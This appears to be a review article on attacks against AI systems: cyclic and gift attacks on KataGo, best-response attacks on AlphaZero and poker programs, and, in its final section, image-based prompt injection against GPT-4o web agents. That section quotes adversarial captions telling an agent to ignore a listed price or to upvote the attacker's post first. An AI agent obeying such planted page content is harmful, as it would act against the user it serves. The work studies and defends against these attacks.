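KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Even without those rules, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. After the team reported the attack, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness probably did not come from the training on rings.

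The gift attack stops working as KataGo searches more, and its win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Only a few moves separate the gift from the revival of the dead group, and the adversary cannot add more, so a slightly deeper search in that part of the board finds the problem. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the adversary can make the decisive mistake happen many moves before the capture. Pelrine managed the gift attack against KataGo at one visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the shapes, but several attempts failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones.

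Even so, the team estimates that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits, so 512 is a strong setting. The gift adversary's wins also can't be explained only by its searching more than KataGo. It and two similar adversaries described below still won between 13% and 29% of their games against KataGo at 512 visits when they did not search at all.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

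The second defense alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary. The team started with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. They trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the adversary, then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round of defense, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play ordinary Go. This method needs more games than training on hand-written positions, but it requires no Go expertise.

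The defense worked within each round. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. However, it seldom reached a 100% win rate, even though these adversaries play badly, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little. It also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When the final network and the original each used 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of their games.

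KataGo received no further training against the last adversary, which won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all the adversaries in the series, it captured rings. The rings varied in size and position, and especially in the shape of the adversary's group inside them. This group was very large in one round and close to the minimum possible size in the last. A person who can defend against one of these versions can defend against them all, by capturing the inside group before the adversary captures the ring, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

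In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more. But the last adversary beat the networks from all nine rounds, even at 4,096 visits, so the team thinks the weaker adversaries did poorly because their training had stalled, not because the defense had worked.

An outside attacker would not have the intermediate networks used to train this series. To test that situation, the team trained two more adversaries against only the final network.

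One adversary is named after atari, the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It gets KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap one point wide between them. A bamboo joint is normally a very secure connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which uses up a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could instead have captured one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari.

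The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other adversary, which passes on its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Training the atari adversary, including the early checkpoint it started from, took about 5% as much computation as training the network it attacked.

The final network was therefore much harder to beat at high visits for an attacker who had not followed its training, though it is less clear how long that protection would last. The atari adversary had stopped improving, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits. The last adversary from the nine rounds trained against at most 512 visits, yet its attack worked at 65,536. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without training against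 that network.

### Testing the convolution hypothesis

Wu hypothesizes that the error comes from a way of counting liberties that a convolutional network would readily learn. If convolution causes the error, a transformer trained the same way should judge rings correctly.

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method but replaced its convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. They trained it for 563 GPU-days using only games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the error from KataGo's games. They estimated that its rating was just below the highest human rating on record at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

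The original cyclic adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. The adversary plays ordinary Go at a beginner's level and should have won none. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting and found it the easiest of these programs to attack.

For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network by the same method. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack did not depend on the transformer's design. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that the transformer may be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength.

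The transformer's 16 layers might be too few to trace a ring across a large board, so the team tested it with a ring on an 11 × 11 board, in a position that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. The transformer also needed only 2,048 visits to lower its estimate for the intact ring to 6.5%. Distance therefore can't be the main problem, although the team does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

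These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause. This transformer did not learn to judge rings reliably, but the results do not show that transformers in general cannot count liberties around a ring.

### Self-play as the leading suspect

The team next suspects self-play, since the vulnerable programs all seem to have learned Go that way. A program that only plays itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If it misses that a ring is in danger, neither side tries to capture the ring, and the games never correct the value head. The team reached this explanation by elimination and adds that the fault might instead lie with deep learning in general. They suggest, but do not test, methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly for unexploitable play.

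Another experiment makes it less likely that self-play fully explains the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Both had ten blocks and learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play. The researchers started games from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed and played each position 30 times against the cyclic adversary. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of these 720 games and ResTNet in 23.91%.

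The convolutional network had never trained by playing itself, yet it usually failed to save its ring. Some of those losses may reflect weak play, as the network was much smaller than KataGo's best ones. But it also predicted wrongly who would end up owning the stones in the ring. Predictions ran from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the network's mean squared error was 2.58. Predicting 0 every time would give an error of 1. Endangered rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples would explain both this result and KataGo's.

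ResTNet's error was 1.07, no better than answering 0 every time, although this average may combine confident correct answers with confident wrong ones. It still lost far fewer games. It was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of smaller KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. In a separate test on a 9 × 9 board, a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of games, compared with 60.8% for the best mixture. Combining the two kinds of block may therefore help with rings in a way that the pure transformer tested by Tseng and colleagues did not.

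But Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet against a fixed attack and did not retrain the adversary against it. Their result is therefore comparable to the May 2023 KataGo network's success against the original adversary, which lasted only until that adversary was trained again. The test also began with the ring already on the board, so it measured only whether the network could rescue the ring, not whether an adversary could induce it to build one.

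### The cost of attack and defense

On one reading, the defenses failed. New adversaries beat every defended program with attacks that an amateur could stop, so none of the programs is human-robust. More search did not solve the problem either. As search increased, the defended programs improved more slowly against their strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves.

The other, more encouraging reading is that defending against a known attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, each defense took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, for a total of 282. The attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that new attacks took more computation to find than the attack on the undefended KataGo.

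The size of that increase depends on how one measures it. Training the original adversary took about 10% as much compute as training KataGo, by the team's revised estimate. For the later cyclic adversaries in the table, the figures are 13%, 13% and 9%, including the training of the adversaries they started from. Relative to the compute used to train the program under attack, successful attacks needed hardly any more than before. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary could have beaten the May 2024 network with 293 GPU-days of compute, about 0.7% of what it took to train that network.

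The transformer is a poor guide to how much computation these attacks need because it took so little to train. The attack on it, including the original adversary's training, took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer. The adversary's additional training alone took 73% as much as training the transformer.

Also, each defense takes little compute only when the defender already has the attack. A developer who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them must first find them, which took far more compute than the defenses did in the nine rounds. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the developer missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, but they also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They therefore recommend work on ways to find attacks with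 less compute. Another possibility is to let the program keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it, whereas every victim in these experiments stayed frozen while its adversary trained.

### KataGo's newer networks

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo had already begun to release larger ones. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because their modified version of the program could not run them without further engineering work. The KataGo project's update log lists even stronger networks from March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an undated announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks as well.

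No one appears to have published a test of cyclic or gift attacks, retrained or otherwise, against any of the 2025 or 2026 networks. Their published ratings do not measure resistance to these attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which are very unlikely to use the attacks against one another. The newer networks have had longer to train on ring positions and may well resist the published adversaries, but it is unknown whether they would resist an adversary trained against them.

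## AlphaZero, poker programs and other exploited game players

KataGo follows the training method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, but adds hand-designed inputs, extra training targets and changes to the network. Tests of other Go programs make it unlikely that these differences caused its errors. Poker programs were also exploitable, though for a different reason.

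### Learning a best response to AlphaZero

If a player's policy never changes, its opponent can treat that player as part of the environment and so faces a single-player problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work on this problem, and the exact solution is the best response to the fixed player. Timbers and colleagues call their learned approximation an approximate best response (ABR). In games with hidden information, each pass through the adversary's search tree starts by sampling what is hidden. In poker, it samples the victim's cards, giving more weight to cards with which the victim's known policy would have acted as it did. Go has no hidden information, so the search skips this step. The rest of the search works much like the basic A-MCTS used against KataGo and takes the victim's moves from the victim's own policy.

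The team first tested the method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The method found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true exploitability of approximate equilibrium strategies for small versions of Goofspiel, a card game, and Scotland Yard, a pursuit game.

In Go, the adversary played two AlphaZero replicas that used 800 visits per move. One replica's value function learned from the final results of games, and the other's from value estimates 25 steps later. The adversary won roughly 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second, even though the second was stronger, winning about three quarters of its games against the first. Both rates are below the 50% that a copy of the victim would achieve.

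The adversary did much better when it started against a victim with one visit and moved up in stages to 800. Timbers and colleagues put the improved result at around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the graph of these results, give the adversary's win rate as 90% against the replica without search and 65% with 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

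A rate of 65% is higher than a copy of the victim would achieve, so the victim has a weakness, but the result doesn't show whether the adversary exploited particular errors or played better overall. The evidence for a specific blind spot is therefore weaker than for KataGo, whose adversary loses to beginners.

### Adding two stones to the board

An attacker can also look for errors without playing a game. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. They then looked for cases where a Go program's value estimate became badly wrong or it chose a much worse move.

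The team used KataGo with 800 visits as the reference for deciding which stones make no difference. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. The same stones could fool KataGo too, so the team also made it examine the move it had rated best before they added the stones.

Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many to examine with 800 visits each. A simple inequality rules out more than 99% of them without any new search by the reference program. If an attack counts as successful when the target's estimate is wrong by at least 0.5, and the added stones may change the reference value by at most 0.1, then the target's new estimate must differ from the original position's reference value by at least 0.4.

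The team tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one successful attack with up to two added stones.

| KataGo's visits per move | Value estimate wrong by at least 0.5 | Move that costs at least 0.5 in winning chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
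| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

An attack counted as successful if it worked anywhere in a game, so KataGo's failure rate on a typical altered position would be far lower. Still, some of the mistakes are crude. In one position, KataGo should capture a large white group. After the team added two stones elsewhere, KataGo with 50 visits saved four of its own stones instead.

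Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed on the rest after discussion. They could confirm all the bad moves made by a network without search, but only 70% of the bad moves made by a program with search, whose mistakes tended to be subtler.

The team also compared four Go programs without search. KataGo was by far the strongest player and its choice of move was the hardest to corrupt, but its value estimates were easier to corrupt than those of two weaker programs. When success required a value error of 0.7, the value attack worked in 94% of games against KataGo, 87% against ELF OpenGo and 84% against Leela Zero.

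Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. The history therefore implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

One of Lan and colleagues' own experiments supports the first part of this objection. Averaging the network's policy over the original move order and a rearranged one cut the success rate of the one-stone policy attack from 84% to 58% and of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. The odd history therefore causes some of the errors, and it could cause more than these drops reflect, since the average still includes the original order.

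Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a game into the positions they found. Their results show that blind spots are common near ordinary positions, but not that an opponent could reach them. They found similar errors in the board game NoGo. In 10 of the 20 games, a network made a mistake that a much weaker program could recognize, although the network had beaten that program in all 1,000 games they played.

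Recent studies of chess and other board games use related methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests language models as chess evaluators by mirroring positions or swapping the colors, which changes the correct evaluation in a known way or not at all. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that learned move preferences can override look-ahead within the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by AlphaZero's method. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) comes closest to an adversarial attack by choosing legal moves that make a model likely to reply with an illegal one. But it targets a model that generates moves, and none of these studies measures how a full chess engine performs against an opponent trained to beat it.

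### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers had studied worst-case opponents for years before the attacks on Go programs. Their main test case is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player holds two private cards and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, match the other's bet or raise by almost any amount. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable.

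The best poker programs of 2016 used strategies calculated in advance, not learned value functions. These strategies were for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They were calculated with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which two simulated players play the game repeatedly and each shifts toward actions that would have done better. The players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

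Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised local best response (LBR), a quick way to exploit poker programs. LBR can query how often the program would take each action with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It first assigns equal probability to every hand that its own cards don't rule out. If the program then raises, which it would do 80% of the time with one hand and 20% with another, the first hand becomes four times as likely as the second.

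LBR then estimates what each of its own actions would earn. It assumes that the program may fold immediately, but that otherwise nobody will bet again. When there is no bet to match, the expected gain from betting b chips into a pot of P chips is

F · P + (1 − F) · [W · (P + b) − (1 − W) · b]

where F is the probability that the program folds and W is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. With 100 chips in the pot, a bet of 100, F at 0.4 and W at 0.45, the gain is 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55), or 61 chips. If LBR's chance against all hands is 0.55, checking is worth 55 chips, so it bets.

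LBR's assumption about later betting is crude, but it can't inflate the result, because LBR plays real hands under the normal rules. Its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, as a trained adversary's are.

The bounds were very high. LBR won 4,020 mbb against Slumbot and 3,302 mbb against Act1, the programs that finished second and third in the main annual competition in 2016. Both would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The competition had not revealed this weakness, since fewer than 24 mbb decided each match among the top three. Its ranking also didn't reflect exploitability, since Slumbot had beaten Act1 but was more exploitable.

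The programs lost mostly because they treated different hands as identical. Unfamiliar bets mattered less, since LBR could win heavily using only bet sizes the programs had planned for.

LBR's winnings depend heavily on its settings. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won 763 mbb against Slumbot. When it had to check or call through the first two rounds, it won 3,763 mbb, because it no longer made big bets too early. Timbers and colleagues' adversary, which had no such restriction, won 1,259 mbb against a reproduction of Slumbot. This is more than LBR won without the restriction, but less than a third of LBR's best result, so a general learned attack can also miss most of a weakness.

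Local best response (LBR) can lose even to an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. LBR lost 536 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand when it used only those sizes, although an exact best response would have won 90. With other bet sizes, LBR won 2,403.

### DeepStack's learned values

DeepStack combines equilibrium calculations with learned value functions. It runs CFR afresh at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy. Early in the hand, it looks ahead to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. This value depends on what cards each player is likely to hold, so the network receives the probability of each player's possible hands, along with the pot size and the shared cards. It returns a value for each possible hand.

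Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that the program beat a pool of 33 professionals by 486 mbb over 44,852 hands. They then ran LBR against it in four settings, and LBR lost in all of them, by between 383 and 775 mbb. The 775 mbb loss came in the setting where LBR had won 2,403 mbb against the program that distinguished every hand. LBR lost 602 mbb in a setting that targeted the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks.

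DeepStack's result against LBR is the best for a learned value function in any of these games, but the test was much weaker than the attacks on KataGo because LBR looks only one action ahead and does not learn from its losses. Moravčík and colleagues say the result does not prove that DeepStack is flawless, and suggest that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

They also prove a bound on DeepStack's exploitability. If every value that the network returns is wrong by less than ε, and CFR runs for T iterations at each decision, the exploitability is less than

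k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More computation shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The theorem therefore limits the damage from small errors and offers no protection against a blind spot, because a single large error makes ε large. The team measured the networks' average error, which puts no ceiling on the worst one. In practice, DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and this breaks the theorem's conditions.

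DeepStack's training may matter as much as its search. KataGo's value head learned mostly from positions from self-play, whereas DeepStack's two main networks learned from about 11 million randomly generated poker situations. The hand probabilities in these situations were meant to cover whatever CFR might encounter, including combinations that good players would rarely produce. This coverage should leave fewer blind spots, though the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the equilibrium calculation. The method would also be hard to copy in Go, because random positions would seldom contain an endangered ring of stones.

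### Whether seeking an equilibrium removes blind spots

Equilibrium methods are meant to fix a known flaw in self-play: a player that keeps adapting to its latest opponent may never become hard to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can move from rock to paper to scissors and back. Population methods try to prevent this by keeping old strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), one such method, finds an equilibrium mixture of the strategies collected so far, trains a best response to that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. DeepNash, a program for the hidden-information board game Stratego, instead trains a single policy toward an equilibrium.

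CFR and the method behind PSRO provably drive exploitability toward zero when their calculations are exact. A program called Cepheus showed that this can work at scale by using a form of CFR to essentially solve limit hold'em, a smaller form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Larger games require approximations, so the guarantee no longer holds. Slumbot and DeepStack both used CFR, but LBR won heavily against Slumbot and lost to DeepStack. The difference must lie in what the programs built around CFR.

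The most thorough comparison, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), found that none of four specialized methods outperformed three simpler algorithms that adjust a policy directly through self-play. The specialized methods were PSRO, a CFR-based method, DeepNash's algorithm and another population-style method. The paper compared the algorithms over 7,000 training runs and calculated exact exploitability in five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex with hidden moves.

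This doesn't show that self-play as KataGo used it is sound. The simpler algorithms needed careful tuning, and the team thinks earlier studies may have missed good settings because those settings reward randomness more than usual. One of the three was designed with equilibria in mind. The games are far smaller than Go, and the experiment tested policies without search.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test with trained adversaries in a larger game, *Street Fighter*. Most policies trained by two-player methods, including PSRO, were harder to exploit than one trained for single-player games. But an adversary trained against the PSRO policy succeeded 97% of the time on one side of the screen and 88% on the other. The comparison with a single-player policy also doesn't show whether PSRO did better than plain self-play.

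Match results cannot show how well a program would hold up against an adversary trained to exploit it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won between 97.1% and 100% of its games against eight existing programs, none of them trained to exploit it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a Stratego program, trained by self-play and using search, that beat the most decorated human player by a large margin. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play to beat the two strongest human players of a real-time strategy game by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Their program also led the public rankings for two months, which gave people some chance to find a weakness, but people searching by hand are a much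 weaker test than a trained adversary.

The benefit of population training for Go is still theoretical. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play does not require randomness, but a population would help if one of its members learned to attack rings. PSRO might well produce such a member, since it trains each new strategy to beat the existing ones. But the cyclic adversary took a lot of compute to train, and PSRO would need a long series of such opponents. The nine rounds of attack and retraining on KataGo were a rough, short version of this process, and they did not remove the weakness.

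## Web agents attacked through the function that scores their actions

A web agent's value function is easier to attack than a Go program's, because it reads web pages on which strangers can post, while a Go opponent has to reach a misjudged position through legal moves. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Chen Henry Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave a first demonstration that an attacker can mislead such a value function and so change what the agent does. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed.

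### A web agent that searches

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by reading web pages and choosing actions such as clicking or typing. For example, a user might ask it to find the cheapest red car on a classifieds site. Most agents take the action the model proposes. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) added a search that tries several actions before the agent commits to one.

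Their agent uses GPT-4o as the policy. It samples 20 answers from GPT-4o and keeps the most frequent actions as candidates. It carries out a candidate on the site, scores the resulting page with a value function, resets the site and tries another. When the search budget runs out, or when a page scores above a set threshold, the agent goes to the highest-scoring page it has found.

The value function is also GPT-4o, with a different prompt and no special training. It receives the user's request, the screenshots so far, the past actions and the page's URL. It rates the task as complete (1), incomplete but on the right track (0.5) or failing (0), and the system averages 20 ratings. On 200 benchmark tasks, the agent succeeded in 24.5% without search, 28.5% with one rating per page and 37.0% with 20. As in tree search, averaging can't remove an error that most ratings share, such as one caused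 by a misleading page.

### An attacker with one listing

Wu and colleagues worked in VisualWebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a classifieds site, an online shop and a Reddit-style forum. Their attacker is an ordinary user with one listing or post, who can't change the user's request, the agent, the site's design or anyone else's content. In the main setting, the attacker may alter a single picture that covers less than 5% of the screenshot, changing each color value by at most 16 on a scale of 256. People seldom notice changes this small.

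The team wrote 200 tasks by hand. Each pairs a user's request with a conflicting goal for the attacker, and a script checks whether the agent reached the attacker's goal. Some goals are to mislead the agent about a fact, such as a price or color, and others are to change what it does, such as making it add the attacker's product to the shopping cart. The team chose only requests that an agent had completed without an attack, and started each run on the page with the altered picture. The attack success rates therefore apply only to agents that open that page, which many agents on a real site would never do.

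The attack works through a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture for GPT-4o. Captioners often run on the user's side with public weights, so the team assumed white-box access to the captioner but not to GPT-4o. The attacker picks a target caption and calculates which small pixel changes would make the captioner more likely to produce it. The attacker then applies the changes, trims any that exceed a set limit, and repeats the process.

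The target caption can differ greatly from a normal one. One describes a jet ski in a driveway, then adds that it is the cheapest item on the page at $500 and that the reader should ignore the $3,500 price label. Another is an instruction to upvote the attacker's post before doing anything else. The attacker's message appeared in 92% of the captions, and the GPT-4o agent without search reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. An agent using the older GPT-4V reached it in 67%.

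### Drawing the agent as a graph

Wu and colleagues draw each agent as a graph to trace where an attack gains or loses strength. The nodes are the web page and the agent's components, such as the captioner, the policy and the value function. An arrow (or edge) shows that one component takes another's output as input.

Each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1 that measures the adversarial influence of the output it carries. This is the highest attack success rate that the output could cause if the attacker did not interfere with any later component. For a caption, the weight is the share of runs in which a policy that followed the caption perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and for an action, it is the share of runs in which the action leads to that goal.

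In the agent without search, the arrow from the captioner to the policy has a weight of 0.92, and the arrow leaving the policy has a weight of 0.31. The policy therefore stops about two thirds of the adversarial influence that reaches it. Adding a component that reads only trusted content can lower the weight further. But if the component also reads the attacker's content, the graph gains another arrow from the page, with a weight of 1, which gives the attacker a second way to influence the agent.

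A weight depends only on what happens earlier in the graph, so researchers can measure it once and reuse it when they change the later components. The result is an upper limit on the attack's success, because a later component may still stop it.

### A clean and a corrupted value function

The team then added the value function from Koh and colleagues' agent, with a search that considers three candidate actions and looks one step ahead. They also tested an agent with an evaluator, which reads the whole attempt after the policy finishes and accepts or rejects it. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes a comment on what went wrong, and the policy tries once more.

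The team compared a clean scorer with a corrupted one by giving the scorer either an accurate caption of the picture or the adversarial one. They separately varied the caption given to the policy.

| Components that receive the adversarial caption | ASR with a value function | ASR with an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, in an agent with no scorer | 31% | 31% |
| The policy, with a clean scorer added | 26% | 25% |
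| Both the policy and the scorer | 38% | 36% |
| The scorer only | 8% | 8% |

A clean value function helps because it usually scores actions that serve the user higher than actions that serve the attacker. If the policy's first choice is adversarial but another candidate is not, the search can switch to that candidate. When both components are under attack, the policy proposes more adversarial actions and the value function is more likely to rate them highly.

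In the last condition, the policy receives an uncorrupted caption, but the agent still reaches the attacker's goal in 8% of tasks. Suppose that in 20 proposals, the policy suggests the right action 17 times, opening the attacker's listing twice, and scrolling once. An agent without search would almost always take the right action. The search tries all three actions and chooses among them using only the value function's scores. If the right action scores 0.6 and the corrupted score for the listing is 0.9, the agent opens the listing. Wu and colleagues conclude that exploring more actions gives an attacker more to exploit.

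Unlike in KataGo's search or in token reweighting, a low policy probability counts against an action only when the system selects the three candidates. An inflated score can also end the search early in Koh and colleagues' algorithm, because the search stops once a page scores above the threshold, even if candidates remain unexamined. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

The evaluator produces similar totals by a different mechanism. With a clean evaluator, 18 of the 25 percentage points come from adversarial first attempts that the evaluator accepted, and the other seven come from second attempts. A corrupted evaluator accepts more adversarial attempts, which raises the contribution from first attempts to 21 points. It also rejects some good attempts and passes the attacker's message to the policy in its comments. A value function returns only a number, so it can promote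 a bad action but can't suggest one. With the attacks in this test, the evaluator's ability to write comments made no visible difference to the totals.

### How strong the evidence is

If each figure comes from all 200 tasks, the attack succeeded in 62 with no value function, 52 with a clean one and 76 with a corrupted one. If these were independent samples, the 24-task gap between the clean and corrupted value functions would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and no value function could be. The conditions share the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether those smaller gaps are real. The evaluator's results show the same pattern, but they share the 31% baseline and so are not fully independent evidence. It is therefore fairly clear that corrupting the scorer makes the agent easier to hijack, but less clear that an agent with a corrupted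 scorer is more vulnerable than an agent without one.

The 8% figure may include cases in which the agent would have reached the attacker's goal by accident. We can't subtract these cases because no condition gives both components unmanipulated captions. They are probably few, since the team chose goals that conflict with the user's request.

Keeping the value function clean is also hard in practice. If the whole agent uses one captioner, a single altered image misleads both the policy and the value function, and the 38% figure applies. The 26% figure applies only if the value function has a source of information the attacker has not corrupted.

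No one optimized the picture against the value function. The adversarial captions contain false claims and instructions for the agent, and any effect on the score is a side effect. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as a lower bound on the risk, and an attacker who tried to raise the score directly might do better. However, Koh and colleagues do not list captions among their value function's inputs, and a value function that takes only screenshots as input would probably be harder to mislead. When Wu and colleagues attacked the GPT-4o policy through screenshots alone, they succeeded 10% of the time.

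The errors also differ from KataGo's, which occurred even though KataGo received the true position. The web agent's value function received a false caption, and its score might have been reasonable if the caption had been true. It still erred, since the screenshot contradicted many of these captions, but the results do not show that it misjudges pages it reads correctly.

Another limitation is that Wu and colleagues attacked an agent with a shallow search, which considers three candidates and looks one step ahead. Koh and colleagues found that this search raised ordinary success only from 24.5% to 26.0%, compared with 37.0% for five candidates and up to five steps. A deeper search would evaluate more pages that a corrupted value function could overrate, but it would also have more chances to find a page that completes the user's request. In Go, more search reduced the cyclic attack's win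 rate without stopping the attack, but nobody has measured the effect for web agents.

This makes it hard to generalize the team's broader conclusion that using more computation while the agent runs can weaken it in the worst case. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models usually resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, though not against every kind of attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar gains for smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when attackers could see it. These results don't conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who added a component that reads the attacker's content rather than lengthening a single model's reasoning.

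On a live website, even a perfect value function could act too late, because the search tries an action before scoring it. The benchmark can then reset the site, but a real shop won't undo an order because the agent gave the resulting page a low score. Koh and colleagues recommend keeping irreversible actions out of the search, and suggest building this rule into the value function. Given the later attack, a separate check that does not read the page's content would be safer.

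### Defenses and the consistency check

Wu and colleagues tested defenses on the agent without search, where the attack succeeds in 31% of tasks. They did not test any defenses on the agent with a value function.

Telling the model to trust images over text and to ignore commands found on a page did not help, nor did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction. Having GPT-4o paraphrase untrusted text before the agent read it lowered the rate only to 27.5%. The team suspects that GPT-4o does better than GPT-4V because it was trained to prioritize instructions from its user and developer over text from other sources, but could not test this.

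The consistency check worked much better, bringing the attack's success rate close to zero. The system sends each image to GPT-4o separately, asks for a new caption and replaces the original if the two disagree. The check requires many extra calls to the model, since 70% of the web pages in the tests had more than ten images.

The check also depends on GPT-4o describing the picture correctly, which the team had already found a way to disrupt. They altered pictures so that four public CLIP models, which measure how well an image matches a text, would match them to the attacker's description. GPT-4o then gave an adversarial caption 38% of the time, although the attacker had no access to its weights. Wu and colleagues reused this figure from the graph as an upper limit on the attack's success rate against the check.

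The true rate could be much lower than the 38% limit, since an agent that relied on GPT-4o's own captions reached the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks under the same attack. But the team calculated that limit without attacking the check itself, and a stronger attack on GPT-4o's captions could exceed it. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence of how well an adaptive attack would work.

An attacker who can insert content into the page may avoid the contradiction. Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* that such content changes the screenshot and the page's text together, so both contain the same false information. Comparing the two would not reveal the attack. This attacker needs more control over the page than a seller who can only alter a picture.

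### Later tests on agents

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to plant content aimed at the value function of a web agent that searches over possible actions. Developers still build such agents. *WebOperator* (2025) uses a prompted reward model to score actions during tree search. In *WebWorld* (2026), one model predicts the page that each candidate action would produce, another scores the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. But *WebWorld* reports only limited gains from this kind of search, which may be one reason few people have attacked it. Most work on planted instructions has focused on the policy. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), for example, trains web agents against an adversary that learns where and how to insert such instructions.

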